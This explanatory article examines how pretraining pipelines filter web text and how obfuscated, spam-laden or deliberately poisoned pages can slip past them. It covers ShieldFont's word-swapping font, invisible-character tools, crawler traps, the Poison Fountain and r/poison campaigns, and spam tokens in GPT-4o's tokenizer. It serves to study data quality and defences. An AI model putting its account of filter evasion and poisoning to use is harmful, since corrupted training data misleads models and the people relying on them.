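# How Obfuscated and Spam-Laden Web Text Gets Past Pretraining Data Filters

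## How web pages become training text, and what the filters measure

A large language model starts out as a program that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. During pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of development, engineers run the program over a body of text called the pretraining corpus and repeatedly adjust it to improve its predictions. A recent corpus holds trillions of tokens, most of them from the public web.

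The web also contains a lot of text that is unsuitable for training. Some of it is random noise, such as the garbled characters produced when a program decodes a file incorrectly. Some is obfuscated text, which its publisher has altered so that a crawler stores something different from what a human visitor sees or understands. Some is web spam, pages and posts made to win clicks or a place in search results. No one can read billions of pages, so developers use automatic filters. How much bad text gets past them depends mainly on what they measure, which is usually something much simpler than quality.

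### From crawl to corpus

An ordinary web page, such as a hobbyist's guide to adjusting bicycle brakes, might have a menu, a cookie notice, and a comment thread in which a bot has posted advertisements for online casinos. Such a page usually reaches a training corpus through Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has crawled the web since 2007 and publishes a new snapshot every month or two. The April 2024 snapshot holds 2.7 billion pages, according to *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's account of how it built an open web corpus of the same name. The snapshot stores each page's code, which a browser turns into something a person reads. The text in the code can differ from the text on the screen, and some obfuscated text relies on that difference.

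Many developers treat the next steps as trade secrets, but the Allen Institute for AI gives document counts for most of the stages in *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on its open language model. The Olmo team started with 104 snapshots containing 252.6 billion documents, many of them repeat crawls of the same page.

The first step is text extraction, in which a program removes the menu, scripts and cookie notice and keeps the blocks that its rules mark as main text. It may also remove casino spam in the comments. Hugging Face processed one 2019 Common Crawl snapshot twice, once from the plain text that Common Crawl supplies and once with a dedicated extraction tool. The supplied text came to about 254 billion tokens and the extracted text to about 200 billion, but the model trained on the extracted text performed much better. Much of the extra text was menus and other text from outside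 the main content. Extraction can also greatly reduce the number of documents. In *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a European Portuguese corpus drawn from the web archive Arquivo.pt, it cut 3.44 billion documents to 1.65 billion before any quality rules ran.

An extractor uses a page's structure to find the main text. It doesn't measure whether that text is worth keeping, so even a good extractor will output an article that is entirely gibberish.

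The next step applies heuristic filters, which are fixed rules that drop a document when some count is too high or too low. The Olmo team first removed addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites. They then dropped documents that were too short or too long, had too many symbols or too few letters, repeated themselves heavily, or contained common spam phrases. The brake guide passes all of these filters. Together with language identification, the filters shrank the pool from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion, a cut of 84.6%.

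In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues describe an unusually systematic way to choose filtering rules. They computed more than fifty statistics on a better and a worse version of one old web snapshot, and derived 16 candidate rules from the statistics that differed most between the two. They then trained small models on text filtered by each rule and kept the three rules that raised benchmark scores the most. Together, these three removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. Some of the rules also catch garbled text, though the team did not select them for that.

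Rules of this sort also discard useful pages. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an English corpus at the Chinese company Meituan and checked the conventional rules one by one. They found that the rule requiring a minimum share of letters, meant to remove garbled pages, also removed pages full of mathematical formulae. With the usual thresholds, the whole set of rules kept 32.6% of their documents. It kept 87.3% after they deleted five rules, relaxed three others and let mathematics, science and code pages skip the stage. They acknowledge that these changes also let more poor documents through. They doubt that any surface rule can reliably pick out an incoherent story or an argument that contradicts itself. *FLUX* (2026), a study of another web pipeline, likewise concludes that removing text that is weak in meaning typically takes a trained model.

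Data pipelines usually identify a page's language with fastText, a lightweight classifier that uses words and fragments of words and takes little account of their order. It separates English from Portuguese well enough, but it is a poor guide to whether English text makes sense, because a scrambled sentence contains the same words as the original.

Then comes deduplication, which the Olmo team did in three passes:

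- The first computes a fingerprint of each document's full text and deletes every exact copy. This took the pool from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion.
- The second compares the short runs of words that documents share and deletes near-copies, such as an article that a second site reposted under its own header. That left 9.8 billion.
- The third cuts long repeated passages out of documents, and removed 14% of the remaining text but few whole documents, leaving 9.7 billion.

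If a dozen cycling sites have copied the brake guide, one copy remains.

Deduplication can remove better text than it keeps. Penedo and colleagues found this when they deduplicated all 96 of their snapshots against one another, which removed about 90% of the text in a snapshot from 2013. They trained one model on the remaining tenth and another on the removed text, after deduplicating the removed text by itself, and the second model was better. On inspection, the remaining tenth had more advertisements, more incoherent lists of keywords and worse formatting. Good pages get copied and crawled again, so deduplication removes many of them, while much of the junk is unique and stays. Deduplication gives no protection against random strings, because they are almost never repeated.

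Mass-produced pages can get past duplicate filters when their details vary. Li and colleagues describe families of pages built from one template, such as a tax calculator with a separate page for every jurisdiction. The names and numbers change enough that the shared runs of words fall below the threshold for a duplicate. Some families contained hundreds of thousands of documents, and in the worst of them 99.96% of the pages were redundant.

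The last step is the quality classifier, a small model that scores how closely a document resembles text that someone chose as good. The Olmo team sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics and, within each topic, into 20 tiers by score. The team used the scores to help decide which documents entered the final mix, and how often. About 3.15 billion web documents contributed to that mix, roughly one in eighty of the original 252.6 billion.

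The order and details of these stages vary between pipelines, but a page that reaches the corpus has normally passed a set of counts, a language score, a comparison with other pages and a test of resemblance, all without anyone reading it.

### Perplexity

The stages that *Olmo 3* lists do not include a perplexity filter, but other pipelines have one, and much of the research on garbled text concerns it. Perplexity expresses how badly a reference language model predicts a text. The model reads from left to right and assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of those probabilities. For a text of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

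$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n)^{-1/n}$$

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the product is 1/64. The fourth root of that is about 0.354, and the inverse of the root, about 2.8, is the text's perplexity. This means the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A string in which every token has a probability of 0.001 has a perplexity of 1,000, whatever its length. Ordinary prose and random characters can differ this much, which explains why perplexity is appealing as a way to detect garbage.

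A perplexity filter drops documents whose score falls outside a chosen range. The CCNet pipeline, used to build several open corpora, keeps text that has low perplexity under a small model trained on Wikipedia. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chip company Nvidia, examines a filter whose model was trained on Wikipedia and books. Both are n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words just before it, so their scores can't reflect a contradiction between a document's first paragraph and its fourth.

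A text's perplexity score also depends on the model used to compute it. A recipe, a chat log or a page of code may score high under a model of Wikipedia for reasons unrelated to its quality. Hugging Face warns that "clean" is too ill-defined to equate with Wikipedia, and that low perplexity under a model of clean text does not always go along with better results on the tasks developers care about. A low score does not guarantee quality either. A page that repeats one common phrase two hundred times can be very easy to predict, which is a reason to set a lower limit as well as an upper one. Because the score is an average over the document, it does not show where the hard-to-predict tokens are.

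### How the two best-known quality classifiers were made

Where a heuristic filter has a rule, a quality classifier has examples, and its behaviour follows from who picked the examples and how.

The first of the two is a fastText model with two labels from DCLM (DataComp for Language Models), an open testbed for comparing training sets. According to the model card from mlfoundations, the group that released the model, text labeled "high-quality" comes from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Text with the other label is ordinary web text from Common Crawl. To filter a corpus, one scores every document for the "high-quality" label and keeps those above a chosen percentile.

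The web text that the card calls "low-quality" is a sample of the web that nobody judged page by page, so it must include many good pages, perhaps the brake guide among them. The classifier learns to tell helpful answers from typical web pages. Spam and noise score low to the extent that they don't look like helpful answers, but the classifier hasn't learned what spam and noise are. The Olmo team built their own classifier the same way and added two sets of chatbot conversations to the good examples.

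To build FineWeb-Edu's classifier, Penedo and colleagues had a large language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, rate 460,000 random web pages for educational value from 0 to 5. Their prompt focused on primary and middle-school knowledge so that the model wouldn't favour highly technical pages such as abstracts of scientific papers. Rating the entire corpus this way would have taken far too much compute, so they trained a linear regression to predict the ratings from the output of an existing embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers. They used 410,000 of the rated pages for training and held back 50,000 for testing. The filter keeps pages whose rounded score is 3 or higher.

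On the held-back pages, the classifier reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 82% at that cut-off. This score measures agreement with Llama's ratings, not with teachers' judgments, and it doesn't show how well the classifier handles pages designed to look educational. The filter reduced FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. With the filtered data, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, and from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions.

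Both classifiers discard much good text. Su and colleagues estimate that each finds only about 10% of the high-quality tokens in the crawl. FineWeb-Edu's classifier favours education and history over business, entertainment and travel. In *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that DCLM's classifier keeps too little writing about code, and that models trained on its selection did worse at programming tasks. A filter that discards this much good text may still often give bad pages high scores.

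### How much each filter keeps

The clearest retention figures come from *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), whose main claim is that a sufficiently large model does better when trained for long enough on unfiltered web text. To test this, they applied DCLM's filters to a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. The first three rows below each show one filter applied alone to the raw sample, and the last two show combinations.

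| Filter | What it measures | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| English | A fastText score for how English the document is | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Duplicate lines, paragraphs and word sequences within a document | 45.3% |
| Stop words | Whether very common English words, such as "the" and "of", occur | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb rules | The three filters above and several similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | The RefinedWeb rules, deduplication and the DCLM classifier | 2.1% |

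If the first three filters acted independently, about 6% of tokens would pass all three. But 13% pass those three and several more, so the filters must reject much of the same text. This is expected, since a page in Japanese fails both the English test and the stop-word test. A stack of filters therefore offers less protection than the number of filters suggests.

The 2.1% figure is probably too high for the full crawl. A small random sample contains few pairs of duplicates, so deduplication removes a smaller share of it. Mohri and colleagues estimate that about 1% of Common Crawl remains in the published DCLM-Baseline.

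More importantly, these figures cover all text, good and bad together, so the table doesn't show the survival rate of bad text, meaning the share of a particular kind that remains after a filtering stage. The English filter discards 72% of tokens, and much of that is no doubt good writing in other languages. A pipeline that discards 98% of the web might still keep most of the English spam that resembles a forum answer. Measuring the survival rate requires running known bad text through the filters and counting how much remains.

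To avoid losing good text, some developers have begun to let pages that a quality classifier scores highly skip the other filters. Su and colleagues found that a standard set of heuristic filters plus a perplexity filter removed 18.1% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rates as high-quality, so they exempted high-scoring pages from those filters. In *Fine PT-PT Web*, a similar exemption added only 0.4% more documents, so the developers dropped it. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is a share of high-quality English tokens and the second is a share of all Portuguese documents under a different classifier. Where such an exemption applies, a bad page that scores well by mistake also escapes the rules that might have caught it.

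### Noise, spam and falsehood

People use "low-quality data" to mean at least three different things. Evidence about one is poor evidence about the others, because the filters respond to them differently and the models most likely do too.

Random noise is text with no usable meaning, like decoding errors or strings of random characters. It does poorly on nearly every measurement in the pipeline, since it tends to have few common words, a low language score, a very high perplexity and no resemblance to a helpful answer. Scrambled text is a borderline case because it keeps some usable information. Mohri and colleagues tested both strings of invented words and real web documents with the words in random order. Shuffling leaves every count of letters, symbols and stop words unchanged, though it should raise perplexity sharply. If a sentence about the capital of France loses its word order, "France"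 and "Paris" still appear together, and a model can learn from that.

Spam that is readable but worthless is harder to filter. The casino advertisement under the brake guide and the four-hundredth copy of a tax calculator are both written in grammatical English. Heuristic filters catch such text if it repeats itself, contains a listed phrase or comes from a blocklisted site. Perplexity is little help because the text is predictable. That leaves the quality classifier, which checks how closely the text resembles its reference examples. The spam that gets through does harm mostly by taking up room in the corpus that could have gone to better text.

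Obfuscated text is defined by what the publisher did to the page, and the version that reaches the crawler may look like noise, spam or ordinary prose.

Fluent text can also be false. Mohri and colleagues give the example "The capital of France is Copenhagen", which has the length, spelling and grammar of the true sentence and only slightly higher perplexity. In the four-token example above, if the last token were a wrong name with a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.25, the perplexity would rise from 2.8 to about 4.2, still far below the random string's 1,000. A filter strict enough to reject the false sentence for its perplexity would also reject a great deal of true but slightly unusual writing.

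The same paper distinguishes false text from junk on theoretical grounds. It argues that irrelevant text mainly changes which inputs a model sees, and that a large model can learn to keep those inputs separate from the rest. A false statement supplies the wrong continuation for an input that matters. For example, a model trained on enough repetitions of the wrong capital for a country will learn it.

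They argue that such text is rare in Common Crawl, and offer a small check that they call very brief. They searched the crawl for pages with keywords matching exam questions in four MMLU subjects, and had a language model judge whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer. Most pages did neither. In medical genetics, the subject with the most refutations, an average of 2.80 pages supported the answer and 0.23 refuted it. In world religions the averages were 5.89 and zero. This is some reassurance about textbook facts, but few people have a motive to publish falsehoods about medical genetics exam questions. The result may not carry over to products, politicians or other subjects that people have a motive to lie about.

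Some recent pipelines do score pages for factual accuracy, though this is still unusual. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a language model with a pipeline much like the one above, whose developers score every web document on factual accuracy as well as coherence, grammar and information density. The nine quality scores that Li and colleagues assign include logic, knowledge and educational value but not accuracy, and the four they use to remove documents are writing, coherence, completeness and safety. A scoring model can only compare a page with what it has already learned, mostly from other pages, and it may have learned nothing about a recent event or an obscure product.

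## Case reports: who puts garbled or misleading text on web pages, and why

Plenty of people have a motive to put garbled or misleading text online, and some explain it in public. Outsiders know about them mostly from case reports: news stories, product pages, forum posts, and blog posts by programmers who took a tool apart. A case report can show that somebody publishes such text and, if they have explained themselves, what they hope to achieve, but not that the text affected a model. Showing that would require knowing that a crawler stored the page, that the page got through the filters, and that the model would have behaved differently without it. Most developers don't publish their corpora, so outsiders can usually check at most the first of these.

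Publishers' motives affect whether they want their text to pass training filters. Spammers writing for search engines don't care whether a filter drops their pages. Many owners who disguise their own writing would be glad to have it dropped. Someone who wants to damage a model needs the text to get through.

### Accidents and advertising

Some web text is garbled by accident. Computers store letters as numbers, and a program that uses the wrong table to convert them back produces decoding errors. On a Portuguese page, these errors usually garble the accented letters and leave the rest readable. The page's owner may never notice, because a browser often chooses the right table when a crawler's software chooses the wrong one.

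Abandoned sites are another source. When the hobbyist behind the brake guide loses interest, casino advertisements pile up in the comments because nobody deletes them. If the hobbyist also stops paying for the address, anyone can buy it. Links help a page rank in search results, so an address that many cycling sites link to is worth money to a spammer, who may turn the old brake guide into a casino page. There are few case reports of such accidents because nobody announces them. Researchers mostly discover them when looking through a finished corpus.

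Spammers deliberately repeat popular search phrases or copy text from better sites to move a page up the search rankings. The practice is older than language models, and most spammers aren't thinking about them. Phrases from Chinese spam in the vocabularies of some released models show that spam does get into training data, though as a side effect.

More recently, marketers have also begun publishing posts meant to shape what people read about a brand in chatbot answers and AI search summaries, a practice they call AI engine optimisation. In AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, argues that this works much like deliberate poisoning. Ford says that, depending on one's perspective, "it might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign". Karin Du Chenne of the market research company Kantar adds that Reddit has an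 above-average influence on AI answers because people there write in ordinary human language.

Answers from a Reddit forum were among the "high-quality" examples used to train DCLM's classifier, so a promotional post written as one person's friendly advice has a fair chance of scoring well. A perplexity filter is also unlikely to drop it. Reddit may be better placed to catch such posts because it can see which accounts act together. A Reddit spokesperson told AdNews that recent improvements block 23 million spam views a day, have caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments, and have cut users' exposure to spam by 20%.

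### Noise at the level of characters

Site owners who don't want AI companies to use their work can add a standard file, robots.txt, that lists the pages crawlers should leave alone. Compliance is voluntary, and Posch (2026) writes in *ShieldFont* that crawlers gathering training data rarely respect the file. Some owners have therefore turned to obfuscated text.

The older methods alter individual characters. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) described four families of them in *Bad Characters*, a paper about attacks on models that had already finished training. They found that a handful of changes, invisible to a human reader, could make translation systems and toxicity detectors fail. The same families now turn up in tools for protecting web pages:

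- **Invisible characters** take up no room on the screen. The stored text has extra codes inside its words, so a program finds fragments where a reader sees a whole word.
- **Look-alike letters** come from another alphabet. The word looks normal, but the stored version matches no dictionary entry.
- **Reordered characters** exploit the codes that let Arabic or Hebrew run from right to left beside English. The order in storage differs from the order on the screen.
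- **Deleted characters** are surplus letters in the stored text, accompanied by codes that make some programs erase them on display.

All four keep common words in the stored text from matching a filter's list of stop words, and they tend to raise perplexity because the tokenizer cuts familiar words into unfamiliar pieces.

The usual countermeasure is Unicode normalisation. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, often has several ways to represent the same letter, and normalisation converts them to a single form. A thorough clean-up also deletes stray invisible codes and maps look-alike characters back to the expected alphabet, but it has to keep some invisible codes that Persian and several Indian scripts need. Odd characters don't prove bad intent. For example, MacWright (2026) notes in *Sans AI* that people on LinkedIn use look-alikes to imitate bold and italic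 type.

Heavy character noise tends to do a model little harm. If the developer normalises the text, the model trains on roughly what the author wrote. Otherwise the filters will probably drop the page, which is the outcome the site owner wanted.

Some developers of text-obfuscation tools acknowledge their limits. *AI Shield*, a WordPress plugin, adds invisible characters to a site's text. Its developer expects it to work until AI companies add a clean-up step, and thinks the real solution to unwanted use has to be social or legal.

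Sans AI is a newer tool that came with bolder claims. Bledsoe reports in *Sans AI is a font readable by humans but not by AI* (2026) that RMIT University, the Melbourne office of the advertising agency TBWA and the Australian Writers' Guild created it. Foley writes in *This free anti-AI font was designed to fool the bots* (2026) that the text looks like the typeface Courier but becomes nonsense when scraped.

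MacWright examined the tool, a browser extension with three settings. The social media setting supplies no font. It combines reordered characters with look-alikes, which MacWright calls "pretty basic stuff" that probably confuses scrapers only mildly. The web page setting replaces letters with codes that have no standard meaning and supplies a font that draws them correctly. It also adds a hidden notice to AI systems that the author withholds consent. A page stored this way contains almost no characters that a filter would count as letters, so a rule requiring a minimum share of letters should drop it, which is what the owner wants.

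Both settings shut out blind readers, whose software reads the stored text aloud. MacWright also has reason to distrust the publicity, because RMIT's earlier font Sans Forgetica, which its makers promoted as a memory aid, failed when researchers tested it, and the failure got less press coverage than the launch.

*Fuzzy Canary* (2026) is a small software package that adds invisible links to pornographic sites to a web page without changing the owner's words. Its developer hopes that a safety filter will then exclude the page. This may not work often, because in a pipeline like the Olmo team's, the blocklist applies to a page's own address, and text extraction may remove hidden links before any later filter runs.

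### ShieldFont

The best-measured protective tool is ShieldFont, a free web font from the Brazilian studio Seneda & Abrucio and the Copenhagen type foundry Playtype. The page's code contains decoy words, and the font contains rules for drawing the original words in their place. Fonts normally use such rules for things like joining an *f* and an *i* into one shape. In a sentence about a knight riding a horse into battle, a crawler that collects only the code stores "engine" where a reader sees "horse".

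The decoys fit the sentence's grammar. According to TechSpot's *This free font can trick AI scrapers into swallowing gibberish*, the studio's dictionary sorts words into roughly 250 pools, so that plural nouns replace plural nouns and past-tense verbs replace past-tense verbs. About a quarter of the words in a block change. Fstoppers' *A New Font Reads Normally to You but Feeds AI Scrapers Nonsense* gives the figure as a quarter of the content words (nouns, verbs and others that carry meaning), which would be a smaller share of the whole text.

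Such care is needed because a fluent sentence with the wrong nouns might get through the filters. Normalisation doesn't help, because every stored character is an ordinary letter in an ordinary English word.

Isaque Seneda and Gabriel Abrucio, the studio's founders, deny that the project is against AI. In Creative Bloq's *Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI*, they say they object to "the idea that publishing is the same as consenting" and want there to be consequences for taking content without permission.

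Accounts of the font's launch date differ. Fstoppers gives October 2025, while TechSpot presented the font as new on 31 July 2026. The project's demonstration page gives no launch date. Both accounts could be partly right, since Creative Bloq describes the current release as version 18, which implies that there were earlier versions.

The founders tested their font against FineWeb-Edu's classifier for educational value. Of the passages that passed the filter in their original form, about one in ten still passed when shielded. In a separate measurement, 55.8% of shielded passages no longer made the factual claim of the original.

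The filter dropped about nine in ten altered passages, although nobody had designed it to detect swapped words. That is a good result for developers and for site owners who want to stay out of training data. Swapping words worked less well for owners who want to keep scrapers from learning their content, because 44.2% of the passages still made their original claim.

Anyone hoping to corrupt a model this way would get few altered claims into its training data. Of 100 passages that passed before shielding, about ten still pass, and if the 55.8% applies equally to those ten, five or six enter the corpus with a changed claim. The true number may be lower, since the passages that still pass are probably those the swaps damaged least. The founders write on GitHub that they don't claim the text "sails through quality gates" or damages a model trained on it.

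The decoy paragraph on ShieldFont's demonstration page helps explain why the classifier dropped so much. It is grammatical, but its narrator "beefed" microwaving something, which is unlikely to score as educational. Researchers have also tested the same classifier on other kinds of bad text. Its high rejection rate here shouldn't be generalised to pipelines without such a classifier, because heuristic filters depend on counts of symbols, letters and stop words, which hardly change when one noun replaces another. A pipeline that relies on those counts might keep far more than a tenth.

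The tool causes problems for people and programs that use the page's code for legitimate reasons. Search engines index the decoys, translation software translates them, and screen readers speak them aloud. In a comment under Posch's article, a reader with poor eyesight who sets the browser to always use one legible font complains of seeing corrupted text with no explanation. Reece (2026) admires the idea's cleverness but argues that "we shouldn't make the web worse to combat AI".

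ShieldFont's makers have built workarounds for some of these problems. In the *Live demo*, people who use a screen reader, a custom font or a translator are asked to uncover the text first. This requires JavaScript, and the browser must solve a puzzle that takes about 2.5 seconds in desktop Chrome. Someone who copies the protected text gets a notice instead of unmarked decoys. The accessibility feature is still in beta, and Fstoppers reports that it doesn't fully meet web accessibility standards. Posch suggests limiting the font to archived pages or pages the owner has already closed to search engines.

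The main technical objection is that a scraper can recover the real words by loading the page with its font, taking a screenshot and running character recognition on the image. More directly, it can extract the substitutions from the font file, which contains the whole list. The team tried this on its own file and recovered every word pair without error.

Nobody, including the makers, disputes any of this. The makers argue that rendering every page is much more expensive than collecting its code. They explain on the demonstration page that a longer puzzle would gain nothing, because a crawler would switch to character recognition once that became cheaper, and only the readers who need the feature would have to wait longer.

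The cost argument is reasonable for a crawler that visits billions of pages, though it depends on ShieldFont staying rare. As long as few sites use it, hardly any developer has a reason to pay for rendering, but those sites' decoys also can't make up much of a corpus of trillions of tokens.

### Traps and poisoning campaigns

Crawler traps work on a larger scale, at least in principle. A trap serves generated pages that link endlessly to more generated pages. Posch names two, Nepenthes and a tool from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. *Scraping the Web?* describes the Cloudflare tool, AI Labyrinth, which places hidden links to AI-generated pages on the sites it protects. Cloudflare says it aims to waste unwanted bots' computing resources and make the bots easier to detect.

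Both aims are protective, and neither requires the text to reach a model, though some of it might if a crawler stores what it finds. AI Labyrinth's pages look legitimate to bots, which suggests that filters may miss them too. But crawlers commonly limit how much they take from one site, and deduplication removes pages that closely resemble one another, so even an endless supply of pages may add few to a corpus.

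The people behind Poison Fountain, a project launched in early January 2026, write on its website that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). They cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that machine intelligence threatens the human species. An anonymous member told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the people involved work for major US AI companies, and described the project as a weapon against a technology that regulation can no longer stop.

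The project asks site owners to direct crawlers to data it has prepared, and promises a "practically endless stream" of it. According to the same member, the data is computer code with logic errors and other bugs. That choice makes some sense because code that runs but gives the wrong answer can look normal, much like a fluent sentence with a false claim. The promise of an endless stream has the same weakness as the traps, since it describes only what a server can produce. Landymore writes that it is not yet clear how many sites will take part or whether AI companies can easily filter out the data.

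Poison Fountain is part of a wider movement whose goal, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (August 2026), is to feed future AI systems misleading or corrupted material until they become less useful. The movement's best-known meeting place is a Reddit community that AdNews calls r/poison and Reddit's spokesperson calls r/poisonai. It dates from January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. The spokesperson told AdNews that Reddit has taken no action against the community because its content is clearly satire.

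The community's most visible success came in June, when members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies. For a while, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated the claim to people who asked whether the president was dead. As far as AdNews could tell, the answer has since been corrected. *AI poisoning*, a Polish overview (Wilkowski, 2026), opens with a milder example from February, when Google's AI Overviews described a cat that wears a top hat, speaks Cantonese and likes sweets.

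Neither case is evidence about pretraining. An AI search summary draws on pages that the search engine finds when someone asks a question, so a false post can appear in the answer without any model having trained on it. The operator can correct that error by removing the page from the results, whereas a falsehood that a model learned during pretraining would persist after the page disappeared. The number of followers also doesn't show how many people post, or how many of their posts survive a filter.

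There is no public evidence that Poison Fountain, r/poison or any crawler trap has changed a released model. This is only weak evidence that none of them has, because a developer that noticed such a change would have little reason to announce it.

Wilkowski doubts that much of this works as resistance. He discusses an article in *The Conversation* that presents poisoning as civil disobedience and compares it with Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat. Critics say that Glaze and Nightshade, two tools that alter images to protect artists from AI imitation, give a false sense of security. An artist has to commit to one form of protection when publishing a picture, while someone who wants to copy its style can keep trying ways around it. Wilkowski argues that an attack would matter only if it made AI useless for at least some critical purposes. He considers training data a more plausible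 target than individual users or prompts, because its volume gives developers less control over its contents.

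## Spam found in released tokenizers and open corpora

Most developers keep their corpora private, but many publish their model's vocabulary, the full list of tokens its tokenizer can split text into. Developers derive this list from a sample of text, so anyone can search a published vocabulary for signs of what the sample contained.

### How a phrase becomes a token

Developers usually build a tokenizer's vocabulary with byte-pair encoding. The program starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It finds the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a sample of text, merges them into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a planned size, about 200,000 tokens for GPT-4o. Each new token gets the next free number, so a low number generally indicates a frequent string.

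A ten-character phrase becomes a token only after a series of merges, each the most frequent one available at the time. The phrase must therefore have occurred many times in the tokenizer's sample, though not necessarily on many pages. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, a code model whose tokenizer sample is public, to a single document that repeats a passage of placeholder Latin.

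Spam phrases also enter a tokenizer's vocabulary more easily in some languages than in others. Many tokenizers split text at spaces before merging anything, so a five-word English slogan can't become one token however often it occurs. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a whole slogan can become a single token. A vocabulary without English spam phrases is therefore poor evidence that the English part of the tokenizer's training sample was clean.

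### GPT-4o's longest Chinese tokens

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 with a new tokenizer that handles languages other than English more efficiently. The next day Tianle Cai, a PhD student at Princeton, listed the tokenizer's 100 longest Chinese tokens. According to MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o's Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024), only three were common enough for everyday conversation. The magazine reported in a follow-up article that more than 90 came from spam websites, mostly pornography and gambling. The longest token advertised free pornographic videos.

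The tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 didn't have this problem. Its longest Chinese tokens were ordinary terms such as "life cycles".

Much of the spam probably came from hijacked pages. Spammers insert advertisements into unrelated websites so that search engines will index the advertisements. MIT Technology Review found that Google had indexed a page on a US National Institutes of Health website that listed a Chinese pornography site, and the pornography site's name occurs in at least five GPT-4o tokens. A blocklist of spam addresses would miss such a page because its address belongs to a legitimate website.

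The finding doesn't show how much of the model's training data was spam. Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* (2024), a post on a linguistics blog, inferred that such phrases made up 90% of the language used to train the model. One commenter pointed out that the tokenizer's sample is not the model's training data. Another noted that spammers often repeat long phrases. Ordinary Chinese words are mostly one or two characters long, so a list of the longest tokens overrepresents spam.

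OpenAI kept this vocabulary for later models. It describes the tokenizer of its open-weight *gpt-oss* models as an extension of GPT-4o's, and GPT-5 has the same Chinese spam tokens. These tokens are left over from the data sample used to build the 2024 tokenizer, so finding them in a 2025 model is no new evidence of how OpenAI filtered its data in 2025.

### Counting polluted tokens

The most detailed study of these tokens is by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, which appeared at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. They define polluted Chinese tokens as those that encode "undesirable, uncommon, or useless content" by the standards of mainstream Chinese linguistics, and sort them into five categories:

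- **Adult content**, whether explicit or implied.
- **Online gambling**, including lotteries and betting platforms.
- **Online games**, meaning unofficial or unauthorised game services.
- **Online video**, such as the phrases "watch online" and "free video".
- **Anomalous phrases**, which are rare, peculiar or out of context.

Twelve people, six of them with doctorates, labelled the Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary. Many tokens look harmless, so the labellers searched for the doubtful ones on Google. If at least three of the top five results were pornography or gambling, they labelled the token accordingly. One token literally means "green grass" but refers to pornographic software.

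Other vocabularies contain far too many Chinese tokens to label this way, so the team fine-tuned a Chinese language model, GLM-4-32B, on the human labels. This detector assigns each token a category based on the top ten Google results for it. The table shows some of the detector's results for tokens of more than two characters.

| Vocabulary | Adult or gambling | All five categories | Share of long Chinese tokens |
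|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and successors | 678 | 773 | 46.6% |
| BLOOM | 8 | 118 | 1.68% |
| Qwen2, 2.5 and 3 | 14 | 48 | 1.00% |
| GLM4 | 6 | 19 | 0.25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 6 | 17 | 0.17% |
| Llama 3 | 2 | 6 | 5.77% |
| Gemma 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.08% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The counts are more reliable than the percentages. The paper's abstract gives 23% for GPT-4o instead of 46.6%, and describes it as the share of tokens with three or more characters that relate to pornography or gambling. But 23% matches the share of all five categories in the full labelled set, which includes two-character tokens. The labelling page in the appendix lists only 923 tokens of three or more characters, and 773 of those would be 84%. Llama 3's percentage is high because it has only about a hundred long Chinese tokens.

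The counts for models other than GPT-4o probably overstate the spam. Zhang and colleagues don't report the detector's accuracy on held-out tokens, and their appendix shows it flagging ordinary vocabulary. The tokens it labels "polluted" include the Chinese for "sexual disease" in Qwen and DeepSeek, the mainstream video service iQiYi in Qwen and GLM, and a recipe instruction about heating vegetable oil in GLM. Some of Qwen's gambling tokens do look like real betting terms. Removing the false positives would widen the gap between GPT-4o and the other models.

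### From token numbers to a share of the corpus

Zhang and colleagues also tried to work out how much spam was in the underlying text. They relied on Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. After building tokenizers on open corpora and counting the tokens, they fitted a curve of the form

$$F(i) = e^{a} \times i^{b}$$

where *F* is the frequency of token number *i*, and *a* and *b* are constants taken from the data. Since *b* is negative, frequency falls as the token number rises. Individual tokens can lie well above or below the curve, so the team also fitted an upper and a lower bound.

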